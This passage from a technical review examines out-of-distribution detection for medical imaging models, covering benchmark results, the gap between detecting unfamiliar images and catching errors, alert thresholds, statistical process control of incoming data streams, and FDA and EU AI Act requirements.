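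Gutbrod and colleagues warn that MDSEns's average of 0.961 may be misleading. The tissue images come from seven types of cancer, and the task model was trained on only one of them. For five of the seven near-OOD sets, the scanner or the staining changed along with the cancer type, and MDSEns had an AUROC of at least 0.989. For the other two, the AUROC fell to 0.715 and 0.738 when only the cancer type was new and the scanner, institute and staining were the same as in training.

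MDSEns uses the network's early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. A different scanner changes these properties, whereas a different type of cancer may not. MDSEns was much better at detecting a new scanner than a new disease. When the cancer type stayed the same and mainly the scanner changed, it separated the new images from the old ones with an AUROC of 0.992. MDSEns could therefore flag nearly every image from a hospital's new scanner.

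MDSEns was still the best of the 24 methods on the two sets in which only the cancer type changed. On the same sets, ViM scored 0.620 and 0.507, and the maximum probability scored 0.602 and 0.537. But MDSEns learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of OOD images, an advantage that is hard to reproduce in a hospital. In this benchmark, the examples came from the same near-OOD data sets as the test images. The other methods could use these examples only to choose their settings.

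Similarly, the change of source could account for most of the high scores on brain scans, although the strokes and tumours may have contributed. ViM detected scans showing strokes with an AUROC of 0.982 and scans showing tumours with 0.970, but those scans came from other collections. When the scans came from an unfamiliar scanner and included only people with normal cognition or Alzheimer's disease, ViM's AUROC was 0.976. The nearest-neighbour method scored higher on the unfamiliar scanner (0.976) than on strokes (0.963) or tumours (0.967).

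### When confidence rises on unfamiliar images

A detector based on confidence does worse than guessing if the model is more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. This happened with the surgical model, which was trained on images of instruments used in human gallbladder operations. When it labeled an image "grasper", its average probability was 79.1% for in-distribution images and 94.0% for images of robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs.

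Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the robotic instruments lay mostly near those of the grasper. They suggest that the model tends to assign the grasper label to instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. Methods that use only the model's outputs averaged an AUROC of 0.337 on these images, so they usually rated the robotic instruments as more familiar than those in the training set. Residual, which uses distance, scored 0.955. The new instruments were apparently close to the grasper in the features that determine the label but unusual in others.

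Reversing the score would fix this test, but a developer could not know in advance when to reverse it. With the tissue model, for example, images from other medical applications tended to produce lower confidence, as the method assumes, and the maximum probability detected them with an AUROC of 0.809.

The surgical model also shows that unrelated images can be hard to catch. Its far-OOD images were of bowel polyps and eye operations. On these images, ViM's average AUROC was 0.553, compared with 0.811 on near-OOD images, and the maximum probability scored 0.325. Only 10 of the 1,000 bowel images contain an instrument, and the model was more confident in labelling the bowel images "No-Instrument" than it was on ordinary images. MDSEns scored 0.985 on the far-OOD images, probably because their colours and textures differ so much from those of gallbladder surgery.

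### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods have high reported scores on diseases absent from training, but some of their tests are easier than Cao's. Yue and colleagues combine text and images to detect abnormalities in endoscopy, in which a camera on a flexible tube films the digestive tract. One branch of their network compares each image with a short description of each normal class, such as "a photo of normal [body part]". To score the image, it adds up all the similarities except the highest, then subtracts the highest. An image with similarities of 5, 0 and 0 scores −5, and one with 2, 2 and 1 scores +1, so an image that doesn't clearly match any description gets a higher score. The other branch calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the image's features, and the detector combines the two scores.

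The detector reached an AUROC of 0.946 on one collection and 0.858 on a harder one when it used the better of two image networks. However, all the in-distribution images were normal, while the OOD images showed disease or treatment, such as the removal of a polyp. The test therefore measures how well the detector separates normal images from abnormal ones, and doesn't show whether it can tell new diseases from known ones.

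The text also added little on the easier collection, where the Mahalanobis distance alone had scored 0.945 with the same image network. On the harder collection, the best earlier method had scored 0.820. Yue and colleagues took the earlier methods' results from another paper.

Abdi and colleagues tested their diffusion method on six data sets and report an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.833, with results between 0.646 and 0.921. Where a data set had only two classes, as for pneumonia, the test again compared healthy patients with sick ones. The other tests are more relevant because the researchers left some classes out of a larger set. On the four data sets of blood cells, skin lesions, and two kinds of tissue, the diffusion method averaged 0.809. The best earlier method, which trained on artificial outliers, averaged only slightly lower at 0.798, and it did much better than the diffusion method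 on one of the tissue sets (0.834 against 0.646).

The skin lesions are the closest to Cao's problem, since a clinic could easily see a type of lesion that its model was never trained on. The diffusion method's AUROC on them was 0.773, which is clearly better than guessing. But skin lesions are usually large and central in the photograph, so the result may not carry over to chest radiographs.

*DIsoN* tests its isolation method on Gutbrod's tissue images. The method detected images from other medical applications with an AUROC of 0.983 and near-OOD images with 0.690. On the two sets in which only the cancer type changed, it scored 0.612 and 0.596. The paper compares the method with seven others, none of which exceeded 0.65 on either set, but it leaves out MDSEns, which had scored 0.715 and 0.738 in Gutbrod's tests.

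These methods improve on the near-chance results of 2020, but not enough for a clinic to rely on them for catching new diseases. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and a clinic sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar images. A detector with an AUROC of 0.983 would then catch about 91% of unfamiliar images. It would catch about 28% at the AUROC of 0.773 for skin lesions, and about 11% at the AUROC of 0.612 for a new cancer type on the same scanner.

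## Whether an unfamiliar input means a wrong answer

A detector that caught every unfamiliar image would still miss many of a task model's errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar images. It would also reject some images that the model could have read correctly. Whether that makes it a bad detector depends on why a clinic wants to reject unfamiliar images.

Cao and colleagues' case for rejection rests on three premises:

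1. Developers validate a model only on images from its training distribution.
2. Outside that distribution, nothing vouches for the model's accuracy.
3. A safe system withholds any answer that nothing vouches for.

The first premise is often true, but some developers also test their model at hospitals that supplied no training images, as happened at Phu Tho. These tests measure the model's accuracy on a wider range of images.

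The premise also depends on the training distribution having a clear boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened everyday pictures in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% with each step. None of these steps is an obvious boundary for the distribution.

The second premise is too strong for the slightly brightened pictures, because tests at nearby brightness levels give some idea of the accuracy to expect. It is too weak for a new disease when the classifier must choose among labels that don't fit, because the answer is then certain to be wrong. A validation score is also only an average, so a model that is right on 95% of familiar images still gets one in 20 of them wrong, and the score can't be used to identify which ones.

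The third premise is a judgement about consequences. Withholding an answer causes little trouble if a radiologist is about to read the image anyway, but a lot if the patient must travel to another clinic, as in Thailand.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers in 1,000 cases

The main objection to the argument is that a lack of assurance is not an error. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 images to a model, with these invented results:

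| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar images | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All images | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, rejects all 100 unfamiliar images. This removes 40 of the 85 errors, but it also discards 60 correct answers and leaves 45 errors among the accepted images. The error rate falls from 8.5% for all images to 5% for the accepted ones.

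Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning here, because rejecting 100 images at random would remove only eight or nine errors. But a perfect error detector would remove all 85 errors and reject fewer images.

Guérin and colleagues ran a similar test with real classifiers, using two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each picture, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, every answer the detector rejected was wrong, but in at least half of the tests it missed more than 7% of the errors. When the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, it missed more of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

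The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it could be much higher in a clinic. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new disease. With 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 50 of the 1,050 errors, or about 5%. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 of the new disease, it misses 50 of 60, or about 83%.

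### Defining "out-of-distribution" by failure

If the aim is to catch errors, an image can be called out-of-distribution (OOD) when the model fails on it. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this definition in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, for a model that outlines the liver on MRI scans. They trained the model on 337 scans from public collections and tested it on 27 from a cancer centre in Texas. They counted a test scan as in-distribution if the model's outline had a Dice score of at least 95% against a reference outline. Thirteen scans met this standard, and the other 14 counted as OOD.

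Woodland and colleagues wanted to guard against automation bias, the tendency of doctors to rely too much on software. The software's outlines affect how much radiation a patient receives during treatment. A doctor normally checks them, but may check less carefully after seeing many good ones, so the researchers wanted warnings on the scans where the outline was likely to be wrong.

Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance. When it used all 98,304 numbers with which the network represents each scan, its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The researchers then reduced each scan to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training scans vary most, and the AUROC rose to 0.90.

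Even so, familiarity did not perfectly predict success. Four of the 14 failures lay within one standard deviation of the training average, so they were ordinary by the detector's measure. Their average Dice score was 88%, compared with 79% for the other ten failures. One of the 13 successes lay more than one standard deviation from the average. The patient had moved during that scan, but the model still outlined the liver well.

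These results are rough because they come from only 27 scans. The researchers also tried eight sizes for the reduced representation and appear to have picked the best one using the same scans, which would make 0.90 optimistic. The paper gives the model's average Dice score as 96%, which can't be right for these 27 scans, because the average would be about 90% even if all 13 successes had scored 100%.

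Defining OOD by failure changes what the term means. All 27 scans came from a hospital that supplied no training scans, so a definition based on source could count every one as covariate-shifted. The failure definition counts only about half of them as OOD, and the split depends on the 95% cutoff, so scans that score 94.9% and 95.1% get different labels.

Whether a scan counts as OOD also depends on the model. If two models train on the same 337 scans and one scores 96% on a new scan while the other scores 93%, the scan is in-distribution for the first and OOD for the second. Retraining either model on the same scans could change whether the new scan is OOD for it. Guérin and colleagues accept this dependence on the model, but they call the images that a model gets right its "scope" and the rest "out-of-model-scope". They point out that a different network will probably have a different scope.

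A separate name for inputs the model gets wrong seems better. If they are called out-of-distribution, the term covers a missed pneumonia on an ordinary chest radiograph and no longer distinguishes a gap in the training set from an ordinary mistake. Woodland and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, but Hendrycks and Gimpel treat misclassified and out-of-distribution examples as separate problems.

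The failure definition also gives strange results for unrelated images. If a pneumonia detector receives a knee radiograph and reports no pneumonia, the answer is literally true, so the image would count as in-distribution. A model can also answer correctly when a disease is missing from its training set, as when one trained only to separate normal from abnormal radiographs flagged tuberculosis. Guérin and colleagues' rule that a new class always produces an error therefore applies only if none of the model's possible answers is true of the image.

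The definition also can't be applied without a correct answer for comparison. Woodland and colleagues had another 23 scans that doctors had flagged for poor quality. The detector placed 18 of them more than one standard deviation from the training average. But nobody had drawn reference outlines for any of the 23, so we don't know whether any of them is OOD by the study's definition.

### Smoke in surgical videos

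Sealing tissue with heat during surgery produces smoke, which drifts across the camera's view. Gutbrod and colleagues used smoky frames to test detectors attached to the model that identifies surgical instruments. They called the smoke "medium" if the instrument was still clearly distinguishable and "heavy" if it was not.

Medium smoke often lies away from the instrument. If the model still names the instrument correctly, a detector that flags the frame has correctly detected a shift, but the flag is a false alarm if it is used to predict errors. Heavy smoke is the same type of shift but is more likely to cause an error.

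Most of the detectors were poor at separating smoky frames from clear ones. The best of the 24, ViM, had an AUROC of 0.724. The maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.320, which means the model was more confident about the smoky frame than the clear one in about two-thirds of pairs.

This could be dangerous overconfidence, or the smoky frames could be easier. Surgeons make smoke with particular instruments, and the model may recognize those instruments well. The model's accuracy on smoky frames would help settle the question, but its reported F1 score of 0.80 covers only frames without smoke.

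Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the model's features contain little information about smoke because the model responds mainly to the instruments. But a change that the features barely reflect may still do harm. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods, partly on skin photographs with ink marks that the training images lacked. They describe such marks as a kind of change that makes models less accurate, yet some marks were much harder to detect than others.

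The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions in colour, than for black ink. To check that colour was responsible, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs and tested the detectors again. They attribute the effect to directions in feature space along which ordinary images vary a lot, and which the Mahalanobis distance therefore gives little weight. A detector's failure to flag smoke or ink is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer is safe.

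### The charge that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues make a more basic criticism of feature-based detectors, much the same as their objection to uncertainty scores. These detectors measure whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, not whether the image came from a different distribution.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

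A better formula for distance may not fully solve the problem, because no detector can use information that the network's features lack. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple classifier the features of both familiar and OOD pictures, an advantage that a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder sets. With the largest network, its AUROC on the hardest set was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. The classifier could draw only a straight boundary between the groups, so a more flexible one might do better.

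Using the OOD pictures to choose the most helpful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one set of OOD pictures made the method worse at detecting others, so a developer who doesn't know which OOD pictures the system will receive can't choose the best directions in advance.

Uncertainty-based methods did no better. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the uncertainty-based methods also accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution pictures.

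Adding an "other" label helped only with outliers similar to those in training. A network was trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly labeled bottles and cans as "other", but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

All of this evidence comes from everyday pictures and text. In medical images, features can reveal a new scanner very well, so the criticism does not mean that detectors never work, but it fits the near-chance results on unseen chest diseases much better. The isolation method trains a new network to distinguish each image from the training set, which comes closer to the question Li and colleagues want detectors to address. This method was much better than the Mahalanobis distance at finding pacemakers.

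Li and colleagues and Guérin and colleagues both criticize OOD detectors, but they disagree about what a detector should flag. Suppose a detector flags an ordinary photograph because it shows both a cat and a dog, and the model has labeled it as the wrong one. Li and colleagues would count this as a false alarm because the photograph is familiar, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success because the label was wrong.

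The two aims can also conflict during training. A developer who wants the instrument model to work through smoke will try to make its features the same with and without smoke, which removes the signal a detector would need. Li and colleagues found a related trade-off when they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, but accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

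### Scoring detectors by the errors they catch

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers often justify OOD detectors as a way to catch a classifier's errors, but then test only whether the detectors recognize outliers. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds, so lower is better.

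Suppose a model is wrong about one of four images. If the detector ranks that image as the least trustworthy, the error rate is 0 when the clinic accepts the one, two or three highest-ranked images, and 1/4 when it accepts all four. The average is about 0.06. If the detector ranks that image as the most trustworthy, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 0.52. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, because it makes fewer errors.

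Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on six image datasets. No method beat the maximum class probability across the whole range of tests. Methods designed for OOD detection did best only when the new images belonged to plainly different classes, such as house numbers sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

One of the collections was medical and contained microscope images of lymph node tissue. On tissue from a source missing from the training set, the maximum probability had a lower (better) AURC than the Mahalanobis distance, 0.063 compared with 0.095, with the same type of network. In Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the maximum probability performed about as well as guessing, and the distance methods were among the best.

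The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A detector that flags every image from a new scanner is excellent at recognizing the scanner, but if it gives all those images similar scores, it can't show which ones the model has misread. This may not be the whole explanation, because the models and images also differed. One medical collection is also not enough to establish that confidence is the better guide to errors in medicine. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three more recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting errors.

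Guérin and colleagues also compared six detectors and found that they ranked differently for recognizing unfamiliar pictures than for catching the model's errors. They suggest fitting a detector only to the training images that the model classifies correctly, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat known mistakes as normal. In their test, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, a small but consistent gain.

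### Knowing when a model has left its validated scope

Detecting unfamiliar images can be useful to a clinic even if the model reads many of them correctly, because the clinic won't know the model's error rate on those images until somebody has checked them. The rate was 40% in the invented table, but in a real clinic it could be 4% or 80%. For familiar images, validation gives an estimate of 5%, and an OOD detector shows the clinic which answers that estimate applies to.

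Methods that predict errors well on familiar images may fail on others. For example, a developer could choose a confidence threshold that catches most errors on familiar images, but many of the robotic instruments that the surgical model confidently labelled "grasper" could still pass it.

For an unrelated image, whether the model was meant to handle it matters more than whether its answer is correct. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* recommends filtering out such images before the task model runs. Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU regulatory guidance highlights the need for systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs.

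These reasons support a weaker version of the third premise. A safe system can give some answers outside its validated scope, but it should not present them as if the validated error rate applied. To do this, it needs separate scores for how likely the answer is to be wrong and how unfamiliar the image is. A knee radiograph with a confident "no pneumonia" might raise only the unfamiliarity score, while a faint, ambiguous shadow on an ordinary chest radiograph might raise only the error score.

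## Deciding which inputs to reject, and what happens next

Before a clinic can act on an unfamiliarity score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an image. The usual method needs only familiar images. A developer runs the detector on, say, 2,000 images that suit the task model, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold just above the 1,900th. The detector will then flag about 5% of similar images.

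With a sample of 200 images instead of 2,000, the true rate of false rejection could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The sample should also come from the hospital that will use the detector, because images from a different scanner may exceed the threshold far more often. Even a well-chosen sample controls only the rate of false rejection, not the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, which depends on what those inputs are.

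### What a flag is worth

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 studies (imaging examinations) to a model, and 1% of them are OOD. The table compares a good detector with one that performs at chance, as Cao's detectors did on unseen chest diseases. Both wrongly reject 5% of the familiar studies.

| | Good detector | Detector at chance |
|---|---|---|
| OOD studies flagged, of 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar studies flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | 495 |
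| Total flags | 590 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 1% |

The good detector has an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width, yet five out of six of its flags are wrong. The reason is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are OOD. If π is the base rate, s the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches and f the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly rejects, the share of flags that are right is

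πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the same detector, this share rises to 68% if one study in 10 is OOD and falls to about 2% if one in 1,000 is.

A detector can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. If a radiographer needs a minute to check each flagged study, finding one OOD study takes about six minutes with the good detector and 100 minutes with the detector at chance, which is the same as checking studies picked at random.

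The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed OOD study is compared with a needless check. Suppose one miss is as bad as 20 needless checks. In the example, the good detector misses five studies and causes 495 needless checks, so the total harm equals 5 × 20 + 495 = 595 needless checks. A higher threshold that wrongly rejects only 1.7% of familiar studies would catch 88 of the 100 OOD ones, again assuming the scores follow bell curves. The total harm would fall to 12 × 20 + 168 = 408, and about a third of the flagged studies would be OOD. If a needless check means a journey to another clinic, as it first did in Thailand, the threshold should be higher still.

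A high overall catch rate can also hide a failure to catch the most dangerous inputs. If 96 of the 100 OOD studies are misfiled limb studies and four show a disease absent from the training set, a detector that catches 99% of the limb studies and 11% of the disease studies still catches about 95% overall. A hospital therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of input.

### Matching checks to inputs

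Because the kinds of input differ so much, a hospital can do better with several checks in a row than with one detector.

| Check | What it can catch | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Missing files, the wrong type of scan or view, patients outside the age range | Files with wrong labels, faults in the pixels |
| Modality and body-part gate | Photographs, misfiled limbs, other types of scan | Another patient's chest radiograph, unseen diseases |
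| Quality gate | Blur, bad exposure, cropped lungs | Sharp images of the wrong thing, defects too mild for the gate |
| Abstention on the diagnosis | Ambiguous images, some unseen diseases | Confident wrong answers |
| Human reading | Obvious misfiling, many diseases that the model missed | Swapped patients, diseases the reader doesn't recognize, studies that nobody opens |

Metadata checks take little computation, but they depend on fields that are often wrong. Güld and colleagues found an error rate of 15.3% in the body-part field. If that rate held for chest radiographs, a rule that rejected every study not labelled "chest" would turn away 1,530 of 10,000 good images. It would also accept a knee image mislabelled "chest".

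A check based on the pixels catches a knee radiograph labelled as a chest radiograph, and a disagreement between the check and the label is a good reason for someone to open the file. Metadata are more useful for properties that are hard to see in the image. A child's chest radiograph may pass a body-part check, but the date of birth in the file is enough to exclude it from a model meant for adults.

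Abstention means that the task model withholds its diagnosis when its confidence is low. It can also prevent some errors on images that resemble the training data, which the other automatic checks are not designed to do. It can't catch cases where the model confidently mistakes a disease missing from its training data for a known one, so the hospital depends on a human reader for most of those. The hospital loses that protection if the software clears "normal" studies without a radiologist.

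Each added check also rejects some good images. Four automatic checks that each reject 2% of good images could together reject up to 8%, or 792 of the 9,900 familiar studies in the example. A developer should therefore measure false rejections for the whole chain of checks.

### Retake, refer, warn or suppress

After an image is flagged, the clinic can retake it, send it to a clinician, show the model's output with a warning, or hide the output.

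Retaking an image helps only if the second one is likely to be better, as with a radiograph blurred by movement, though the patient then receives a second dose of radiation. A second image is unlikely to be better when the eye has a dense cataract, or when the model rejects a bedside radiograph because of its geometry. A misfiled image needs a corrected label and perhaps a different model, and the patient needs to come back only if the right image is missing.

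Referral suits correctly acquired images that fall outside the model's scope, such as one showing a disease the model was not trained on. It works best when staff send the image to a specialist instead of sending the patient. In the Liberian eye study, most people referred for an examination never completed it. A clinic without a specialist on site can ask one to review flagged images remotely, as the Thai clinics later did.

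Showing the output with a warning preserves answers that may be right. In the example, 495 of the 590 flagged studies are familiar, and the model's output is probably correct for most of them. Hiding the output loses those answers, but it is better for an unrelated image, where the output is meaningless and can only mislead.

Software that hides an output still needs a rule for where the study goes in the reading queue. If a missing result counts as a low score, the study goes to the bottom, just as it would if the model had wrongly scored it too low. It is safer to place the study where it would have been without the model, or higher.

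### Warnings and over-reliance

A warning is useful only if the reader acts on it, and there is reason to expect both too little trust and too much. In the example, a radiologist who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 84% of the time, so dismissing flags would be an easy habit to learn.

The opposite risk is over-reliance, the automation bias that Woodland and colleagues wanted to guard against. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds that users may be less likely to notice a change in a device's performance if the device is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement, or if one professional uses a prediction and another sees the patient later. The FDA gives no data for this, and Woodland and colleagues are also making a prediction, so neither source shows how often clinicians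 ignore a justified warning or accept a wrong output.

Refusing an image outright can also backfire. If staff edit the image, as some of the Thai nurses did, it might pass the quality gate without showing any more of the retina.

A detector could increase over-reliance if readers assume that an unflagged answer is right. If the model gets 5% of familiar images wrong, the 9,405 familiar studies that the detector accepts still contain about 470 errors. The interface should therefore describe an unflagged image as "within the tested range", without suggesting that anyone has checked the diagnosis.

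The wording of the flag probably matters too. A radiologist can confirm "this appears to be a knee" at a glance but has no quick way to check "unfamiliar image, score 0.93". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, which is mainly about how to choose a detector, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend finding out which features of a case produced its high score and asking clinicians whether those features make medical sense.

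### Choosing a detector

Nobody can test a detector on every possible input, so Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest building tests from groups of patients that the developer already has. They describe three kinds of group:

- patients outside fixed entry criteria, such as an age limit
- patients outside criteria that change over time, such as those receiving a certain treatment
- patients with a new or rare disease

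Developers usually exclude some patients when they prepare the training set, and can use them as out-of-distribution test cases. If too few excluded patients are available, the developer can withhold a group from training, fit a new detector to the remaining patients and test whether it flags the withheld ones. For a lung model trained on adults, the developer could first test the children's radiographs and lateral views removed from the training set, then a withheld disease such as pneumothorax. If the detector relies on the task model's features, the developer must also retrain the task model without the withheld group, because the features may otherwise already reflect the "new" disease.

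Zadorozhny and colleagues tried this on tables of intensive-care records from Amsterdam, not on images. The task was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. They trained the detectors on records from patients' last day in intensive care, then tested them on records from earlier days. A good detector should rate records as more unfamiliar the further the patient is from discharge. Five of the six methods showed this pattern. The sixth did not, which counts against using it.

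A normalizing flow, which estimates how probable each record is, performed best in several tests. It separated 130 COVID-19 patients from the familiar ones with an AUROC above 0.90, while three other methods scored above 0.70. However, the public version of the Amsterdam records covers 2003 to 2016, and if the training records came from those years, later changes in treatment could have made the COVID-19 patients easier to recognize.

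A developer of an image model can copy this procedure, but the same method may not perform best on images. GLOW, which assigned higher probabilities to unrelated pictures than to chest images, is also a normalizing flow. Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that images are more prone to this failure than tables because neighbouring pixels are closely related.

They also warn that a detector may flag patients from a small but important class. In their data, only 4.9% of patients died or were readmitted, and the model is meant to identify those patients. Similarly, a chest detector with a false rejection rate of 5% overall could reject 40% of the images showing a known finding that appears in 1% of radiographs. A developer can check for this by calculating the false rejection rate separately for each label. There is no settled way to combine the results of several tests into one choice, and Zadorozhny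 and colleagues say it depends on the application. A hospital whose main problem is misfiling should give more weight to results on limb radiographs than a hospital preparing for a new infection should.

### When the whole stream changes

The flags discussed so far each concern one odd image in an otherwise normal stream. When a hospital replaces its scanner, opens a children's ward or starts receiving patients from another region, many images change a little, and perhaps none looks odd enough to flag.

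Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested a method for both problems. Statistical process control comes from manufacturing, where engineers use it to separate the ordinary variation in a product from a change with a cause that they can find and remove. The researchers, who work at the FDA and two American universities, trained a network to separate healthy from abnormal chest radiographs in ChestX-ray14. They then measured how closely each new image's features matched the average features of the training images, using the cosine similarity

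cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where A and B are the two lists of features. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method flags a single image if its similarity lies more than three standard deviations from the training average (the "3-sigma" rule).

The rule caught 98.4% of images that were not chest radiographs, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and bone X-rays, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the chest radiographs. It caught 85.4% of children's chest radiographs and wrongly flagged 14.9% of the adult ones. If 1% of studies were OOD, about half of those flagged would be OOD in the first case, but only about 5% in the second.

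The difference in false rejections is puzzling because a detector with fixed limits rejects the same share of the same adult radiographs, whatever else is in the test. Something other than the unfamiliar images must have changed between the two tests, such as the features, the limits or the choice of adult images.

It is also unclear how much of the paediatric result reflects age. The children's images came from a different collection, so the method may have flagged them partly because of their source. When Zamzmi and colleagues tested images from PadChest, the Spanish collection, the method flagged 85.2% of them, almost the same share as for the children.

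The researchers simulated a hospital that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. In the test with non-chest images, such images made up 0–1% of each day's total in the first month and 2–4% in the second. The method averaged each day's similarity scores and looked for a change in the average.

Averaging can hide even an extreme image. Suppose a knee radiograph scores 10 standard deviations from the average chest radiograph. The 3-sigma rule would easily flag it individually, but among 100 images it moves the day's average by only 0.1 standard deviations. The average of 100 images normally varies by about that much, so the day would look ordinary.

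A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, picks up small changes by adding them together over several days. For an upward change, it is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

where xᵢ is the average on day i, μ₀ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A matching sum tracks downward changes. The method raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four for h.

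Suppose the daily average rises by exactly one standard deviation and stays there. Each day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum, which passes 4 on the ninth day. With ordinary daily variation, a 3-sigma rule applied to the same averages would have about a 2% chance of raising an alarm each day, so the hospital would wait about six weeks on average. A smaller k or h gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

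In the simulation, CUSUM detected the extra non-chest images on day 31, the day they began, while the 3-sigma rule performed poorly on the daily averages. In a similar test, the share of CT slices in the wrong orientation rose to 3–5%. CUSUM raised an alarm after two days, and the 3-sigma rule flagged day 34.

CUSUM also quickly detected a rise in children's radiographs to 3–5% of each day's images, but it had already raised false alarms before the rise. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest this happened because some of the children were old enough to look like adults. That could explain a failure to detect children, but it does not easily explain false alarms on days when nearly every image showed an adult. It also conflicts with Roberts and colleagues' description of what appears to be the same collection, in which the children were aged one to five.

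These simulations used sudden changes, so they do not show how quickly the method would detect a gradual change over a year. Zamzmi and colleagues say that their thresholds can adjust to incoming data, although they describe setting them from the training images. If the thresholds adjusted automatically, a slow decline in image quality could shift them too and never trigger an alarm.

An alarm about the whole stream of incoming images calls for a different response from a flag on one image. Retaking today's radiographs would not help if the cause is a new scanner. Zamzmi and colleagues stress that their method detects a change but does not identify its source, which could be the patients, the site or the way staff acquire images. Staff can look for new equipment, software updates or changes in referrals, then have radiologists check a sample of the model's recent outputs. If the model is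 still accurate on the new images, the hospital only needs to set new limits for the alarm. If it isn't, the hospital should restrict or suspend the model until the developer has corrected it.

### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled device software covers both single inputs and changes over time. It recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs and list the compatible imaging equipment and acquisition protocols. If losing an input could prevent the device from producing an output, the labelling should explain the consequences. Manufacturers should also describe any settings that users can change, such as alert thresholds.

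For devices already in use, the FDA recommends a plan for detecting changes in performance and their possible causes, such as changes in the patients, shifts in the input data and files corrupted by the data pipeline. The plan should also cover corrective action and how the manufacturer will inform users. A shift does not always endanger patients, and the FDA asks manufacturers to assess its effect on safety.

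The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for a device that needs full premarket approval. Separate regulations already require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

The guidance is still a draft, which the FDA marks "not for implementation", and even the final version will not be binding. The FDA had it on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. A separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already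 final and covers changes to an AI device that the manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A misrouted knee radiograph seems to be the kind of inconsistency Article 15 is meant to cover, but the article does not require an OOD detector or set a minimum catch rate. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias.

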